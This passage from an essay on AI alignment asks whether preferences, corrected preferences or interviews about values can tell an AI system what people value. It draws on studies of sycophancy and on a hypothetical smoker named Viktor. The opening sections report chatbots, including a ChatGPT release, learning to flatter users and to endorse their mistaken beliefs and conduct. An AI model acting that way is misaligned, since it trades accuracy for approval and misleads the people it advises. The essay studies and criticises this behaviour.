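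The tests before the launch had the same weakness as the training, because users' approval can't reveal that a chatbot has learned to seek approval at the expense of accuracy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

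Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If answers that agree with the belief score higher on average than answers that correct it, training the model slightly towards higher scores will make it agree more often. The size of the increase depends on how often the model agreed beforehand.

Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief in 30% of its answers, and agreeing answers score 0.41 higher than corrections, which corresponds to a 60–40 split of votes in their favor. After training, the model agrees in 39% of its answers if k is 1 and in 76% if k is 5. If it had originally agreed in only 1% of its answers, training with k at 5 would raise this to about 7%. Training therefore adds fewer agreeing answers when the model already corrects people reliably.

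The three researchers propose lowering the scores of answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. To apply this penalty only where the user is mistaken, someone first has to identify the mistakes. That is manageable for a wrong calculation, but much harder when a man describes a quarrel with his sister and asks whether he was right.

### How people rate flattering advice

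Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels of this kind. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the community had decided that they had. Eleven leading language models still endorsed the person's behavior in 51% of cases on average.

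The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either supportive or critical. Afterwards, those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with the critical one, and 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

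People also rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would make it more supportive, which would leave users less inclined to make up with their friends.

Some participants may have rated the flattering chatbot highly without having a taste for flattery. Participants often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so some may have wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had got one. Their high rating would then be a mistaken judgement of accuracy. Someone who knows he is being flattered and enjoys it would give the same rating. If both learned that the chatbot takes everyone's side, only the person who wanted an impartial opinion would have reason to change his rating.

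The experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as support. The higher ratings for supportive replies may therefore partly reflect a dislike of criticism. The researchers measured intentions soon after the conversation and didn't follow participants to see who apologised. In the live conversations, nobody else had judged the conflict, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been in the right.

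### Instructions, experts and written principles

Developers can reply that they give raters instructions, employ experts and write down how the chatbot should behave, rather than just asking strangers which answer they like. These measures all help, to different degrees.

A precise question makes clicks easier to interpret. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores was due to the answers and how much to hidden context. In one version of their method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation when raters judged only helpfulness, 77% when they judged only harmlessness, and 53% when the two sets of judgments were mixed. However, raters can be consistent without answering the question. If they all treat length as a sign of helpfulness, the answers will account for their choices very well, and the reward model will learn to favour length.

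Expert raters are most useful when judging an answer takes expertise. If 95% of them notice the serious error in a, b's fitted score is higher than a's by ln(19), or about 2.9, whereas with ordinary raters a's score was higher by 0.41. For some tasks, a company can run code or check a proof instead of asking for opinions. But expertise can't determine whether a reader wants 53 words about necklaces or 356.

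Choosing raters for their judgement also means deciding whose judgement counts. According to Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), OpenAI restricted the raters for GPT-4 to people who agreed with its researchers' preferences. This reduces disagreement whether the researchers are right or merely share a point of view.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when ChatGPT began flattering users. The principle had little effect because no test before the launch checked for sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests and block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

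Principles and instructions also change what a rater's click is evidence of. If a rater finds balanced answers dull but chooses them because the guidelines require it, her clicks are evidence of how well answers meet the guidelines. The company may need exactly that, but it can't cite her clicks as evidence that people like balanced answers.

A company could separate these things by asking raters separately which answer they enjoyed more, which they thought was more accurate, and how much any error would matter to them. Many of the 60 who liked the flattering answer would probably still say they enjoyed it, and some might change their minds about its accuracy once someone pointed out the error. The company would then have several scores for each answer instead of one, and would have to decide how much enjoyment makes up for an error.

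## Can people's values be recovered by correcting or questioning their preferences?

Viktor, a hypothetical smoker, orders his groceries online every Sunday morning for delivery on Thursday evening. The shop sells cigarettes, but he never adds any to his order. Every Thursday, on his way home from work, he buys a packet at a kiosk for 9 euros.

One way to find out what Viktor values is to correct his choices, by working out what he would choose if he were thinking clearly. Another is to ask him for his reasons. Economists have done most of the work on the first approach, and some AI researchers have recently tried the second.

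### What Viktor would want with a clear head

John Harsanyi thought that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person. In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in 1982, he called this principle preference autonomy. He also accepted that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, so he distinguished their manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

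This works well if Viktor's mistake is factual. If he smokes a "light" brand because he believes it is harmless, we can ask what he would do if he knew it was harmful. But suppose he is a nurse on a lung ward and has no false beliefs about smoking. Then the answer depends on his state of mind. On Sunday he is calm, but he may have forgotten how miserable an evening without cigarettes is. On Thursday he knows exactly how much he would enjoy a cigarette, but he is craving one. Harsanyi's definition doesn't specify which of these states is better suited to rational choice.

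Harsanyi also wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from any measure of social welfare, even when they are a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This is a good reason for a government to ignore such preferences, but it doesn't correct them, because Viktor may still want his rival to lose his job even after thinking about it carefully.

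### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a rule that doesn't require any guesses about Viktor's state of mind. They separate the options on a menu from the circumstances in which someone chooses, such as the time or the order of the options. If X is the menu and d the circumstances, C(X, d) contains the options he is willing to choose. He unambiguously chooses x over y if

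y ∉ C(X, d)

for every menu X that contains both x and y, in all circumstances d. In other words, he never chooses y when he could have x.

Suppose Viktor ranks three options for Thursday evening like this:

| When he chooses | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday morning | no cigarettes | a packet for 9 euros | the same packet for 12 euros |
| Thursday evening | a packet for 9 euros | the same packet for 12 euros | no cigarettes |

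The two rankings agree only that a packet for 9 euros is better than the same packet for 12, so the rule ranks those two options but leaves open whether either is better than no cigarettes. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps. They proved that their rule never produces a circular ranking, unlike the stamp collector's preferences, and that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

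The gap matters for policy. Suppose a tax raises the price to 12 euros and Viktor keeps buying. By this rule the tax makes him worse off, leaving aside what the government does with the money. Now suppose a second smoker also refuses cigarettes on Sundays and buys them on Thursdays, but quits when the price reaches 12 euros. We can't tell from the rule whether the tax helps or harms him, although getting people to quit is a main purpose of such taxes.

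To get an answer for the second smoker, an economist has to leave out some of his choices, a separate step that Bernheim and Rangel allow and call pruning. The tax counts as helping him if his Thursday choices are left out, and as harming him if his Sunday choices are. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is further from temptation. Others would trust the later one because people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice can't settle which to trust, and they want economists to state and justify their reasons for any pruning.

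Their rule assumes that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever produced them. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach as a way to avoid assumptions about people's underlying aims that may be impossible to check.

But the approach deals with inconsistent choices, and Sen's problem also arises with consistent ones. In his garden party example, a guest won't sit in the most comfortable chair unless the host leads him to it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating something as a feature of an option only if it stays the same when somebody else chooses. This rule counts the colour of a car as a feature but excludes the fact that the guest took the chair himself. Without that fact, his choices show only that he always picks a worse chair. A host who followed the rule would therefore lead him to the worse chair, when he would have been delighted with the good one.

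### Is there a clear-headed chooser inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the project of working out what people would choose without psychological distortions. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent who knows what it wants but is trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. They doubt that such an agent exists.

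One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Receiving the mug first doesn't seem a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Whatever time the snack would arrive, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they decided in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Again, the difference looks irrational, but neither choice is obviously the mistake.

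Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine his double, SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he still has to weigh health against enjoyment. There may be no correct way to do this that he could find by reasoning. If so, he too can take whichever is more prominent without making an error.

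Consistency alone doesn't determine whether Joe prefers the cake or the fruit, since always taking either one would be consistent. A defender of correction who drops the inner agent and asks only that Joe's preferences be consistent would therefore need Joe to settle on one, and until he does, nobody else can discover which it is.

Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are reasonable. A household on an expensive electricity tariff has made a mistake if it could buy the same electricity for less, because people want to pay less for the same thing. They also allow that a model of two conflicting systems in the mind may describe drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

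Viktor may be like this. If he says on a Thursday evening, with the packet in his hand, that he wishes the kiosk would refuse to serve him, then he agrees with his Sunday self about which choices should count. He is ranking his own rankings, as Sen suggested people can. But if he says it only on Sundays, his Thursday and Sunday selves disagree about which choices should count as well.

Without such help from Viktor, somebody else has to decide which influences are distortions. In a list quoted by Infante and colleagues, Hausman, who supports correction, includes inattention, addiction and conformity among the flaws that make preferences a poor guide to welfare. Suppose Viktor gives up smoking because all his friends have. He is conforming, but hardly anyone would call his decision distorted and try to correct it. If he had started smoking because his friends did, many people would call that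 a distortion. The psychological influence is the same in both cases, but we judge them differently because we think smoking is bad for him.

### What people look for

Edelman would instead ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. He points out that a choice from a menu comes late in the process. When he picks one witty remark to make to his colleagues, he has already decided to look out for witty remarks, and he thinks this earlier decision, which he calls an attentional policy, reveals more about him.

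Only some attentional policies are values in Edelman's sense. A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash, and an employee chooses his words carefully because his boss fires people who don't. Neither policy is a value, but a third person's policy of being honest with her friends is, because she thinks honesty is part of a good friendship. An interviewer can check by asking whether the person would let a clone follow the policy for them if the results were the same. The driver would gladly let the clone watch the road, but the honest friend would want to be honest herself.

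Edelman sets aside people's visions of what is right for everyone, so under this definition the landlord's belief that the law should protect tenants wouldn't count as one of her values. Even a perfect interview of this kind would miss that belief, which explains her vote.

Edelman's main case is Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says that the job is the only way her children can eat, that she would feel crushing guilt if she turned it down, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman would ask what else she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, he expects that she found many different ones, and her choice expresses her values. If she was looking for any job that would feed her family, he expects a narrower list, and her choice mainly shows that her situation is difficult. He would count only the first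 kind of choice when judging welfare. In the second case, he would ask Janet whether she wishes her situation had been different.

The length of the list is weak evidence, since Janet may have considered few options because she had few. Feeding her children may also be what she means by taking responsibility. Ignoring her choice would be dangerous, because if a city left it out of its calculations and closed the company, she would lose the income that feeds her family. Edelman's follow-up question is more useful, since Janet can answer that she wants a better job without implying that she would be better off with none.

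### Five hundred interviews about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried this approach on 500 Americans, a sample representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three requests someone might send to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

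A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about how an AI system should respond. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it or for a story from the person's own life. It summarised the answers on a "values card" that the participant could edit, with a title and a list of things to pay attention to. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

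Next, participants read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. Each link points from one value to another that most participants thought wiser in a particular situation. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages. If some people think B is wiser than A, and others think C is wiser than B, both judgements raise C's rank.

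About 89% of participants felt that the process, which took them about 15 minutes, represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the process would bring out the views of people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, whereas it would have slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because the value came up in only about 13 (22%) of the 60 conversations.

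Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that the cards were accurate either, because people tend to rate flattering answers highly, and a card that describes someone's motives in noble terms is flattering. The researchers also had GPT-4 write the stories so that each move looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. They could test this by showing other participants an equally well-written story about the opposite move. If most of those participants also called that a gain in wisdom, the links would reflect GPT-4's writing more than people's values.

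### Do reasons escape the faults of statements?

Interviews about reasons avoid some of the problems with ordinary surveys. Edelman's interviewer asks about recent occasions when a policy mattered, which options the person noticed because of it, and when it doesn't apply. Someone who is only repeating a phrase they heard and liked will soon run out of answers.

The questions are less effective against self-flattery, since almost anyone can remember a few occasions when they were honest or brave. They also can't uncover influences that people don't notice. A man choosing a snack in the late afternoon can describe what he looked for without realising that hunger made him look for it.

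Edelman's tests don't help with people who have learned to want little. Suppose a widow in a poor village is always looking for ways to be no trouble to her sons, and thinks this is part of being a good mother. She can give dozens of recent examples, and she wouldn't leave the task to a clone. By these tests, it is one of her values. That may be right, but she may also have learned to pay attention to her sons' needs because nobody ever paid attention to hers.

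Edelman admits that his method takes more introspection and eloquence than choosing does, and that its results are much harder to verify. He suggests that behaviour could provide some evidence. For example, if a woman says she shops for quality, her purchases may show whether she really buys the cheapest thing.

### What should an AI assistant follow?

One Thursday evening, Viktor tells his AI shopping assistant to get him the cheapest cigarettes it can find. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that an AI system could follow. Here is what each might mean for Viktor:

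| What the assistant follows | What it might do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| His instructions | Order a packet from abroad that arrives in three weeks | It takes him too literally |
| His intentions | Find the cheapest packet he can have tonight | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| His revealed preferences | Order a packet every Thursday on its own initiative | It treats an addiction as a reason to buy |
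| His informed preferences | Whatever he would want if he were rational and informed | Somebody has to decide how to correct him |
| His interests | Refuse, and suggest nicotine gum | What is good for him may be unfair to others |
| Moral values | Buy cigarettes for him, but not for his 15-year-old nephew | People disagree about morality |

Gabriel says that following informed preferences requires a "corrective lens", so an AI system can't learn them from observation alone. Correction may not be enough either, because a rational and well-informed person can still want to harm himself or others.

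Gabriel favours moral principles, partly because they can combine the other items on the list. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they wish unless they harm somebody else. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. This differs from finding out what Viktor values, and an assistant could follow fair principles while knowing very little about him.

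*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is at best a sign of something more basic. People may also have no common scale for values such as health and pleasure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that learning a single reward function from people's choices suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade off their values.

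Instead, they want each AI system to follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A tobacconist's system would check customers' ages, and a pharmacist's would mention health risks. Neither would need to predict what Viktor would choose with a clear head. This is an advantage because it is easier to check whether a system follows a public standard than whether it has correctly inferred someone's true wishes.

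They propose holding a general-purpose assistant to the standard of a good assistant. This leaves the same problem, because a good human assistant would also have to decide whether Viktor's request on Thursday overrides what he said on Sunday. People could agree on a convention, such as following the latest request unless the user has ruled it out in advance. That might be a fair and predictable way to decide what the assistant does, but it wouldn't establish what Viktor values.

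### Thick models of value

Some of the same researchers still want AI systems to represent what people value. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of someone who puts her career before her relationships. A record of her choices looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A preference ranking doesn't include reasons, so it can't represent that she values honesty because it makes trust possible.

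Edelman and colleagues also criticise the written principles that AI companies give to chatbots, because such texts can mix values with slogans and vague wishes. They propose "thick models of value", which would distinguish values from tastes, fads and addictions, and show how values support one another. If a user asks for help with his health, for example, an assistant might find out that he wants energy and joy rather than the longest possible life. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

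They make the same objection to corrected preferences that came up in the smoker's case. Someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and that can't be determined from preferences alone. But thick models need such judgements too. If a woman's ambition began as pressure from her parents when she was ten, someone has to decide whether it has become her own. The advantage of a thick model is that this decision is explicit, so she can dispute it.

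In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers didn't define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

Their choice of papers probably raised the second figure, because they looked for work from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers closely tied to training on human preferences. Some of their classifications were also unreliable. Two readers agreed in about 86% of cases on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but in only 53% on whether its idea of values was thick or thin. The study is good evidence that one large branch of the field relies on preferences without much discussion of values, but it can't show how common this is across the whole field.

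### The case for counting choices

Researchers have good reasons for using preferences, one of which is that they take less time to collect than interviews. Conducting 500 interviews of 15 minutes each takes 125 hours and covers three questions. Visitors to LMArena, who only had to pick the better of two answers, cast more than 200,000 votes. People who find it hard to explain themselves can also take part, since choosing requires no explanation.

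Choices also show what people give up. Viktor may sincerely say that he values his health, his savings and his evenings, but every Thursday he gives up some of his health and savings for his evening. A list of his values wouldn't show that trade-off. Edelman replies that attention is scarce too, so a person who looks for one thing overlooks others. That is true, but an interviewer usually has to take people's word for how they divide their attention.

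Counting choices also makes it harder for researchers to substitute their own values. An official who is allowed to correct Viktor's preferences can call any preference he disapproves of a distortion. Edelman and colleagues answer that nobody can ask about every comparison, and that choosing which ones to ask about already requires a view of what matters. Bernheim and Rangel admit that economists can disagree about what counts as part of an option, but their rule gives the same result to any two economists who agree on that and on which choices to include. Two interviewers could write quite different values cards after talking to the same person. Klingefjord and colleagues could measure how much the cards differ by having two chatbots interview each participant separately.

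How much questioning is worthwhile depends on the decision. If Viktor's assistant only has to choose a loaf of bread, it can go by what he usually buys. With cigarettes, his choices conflict and a mistake could seriously harm his health, so the assistant should ask him on both a Thursday evening and a Sunday morning what he wants it to do.
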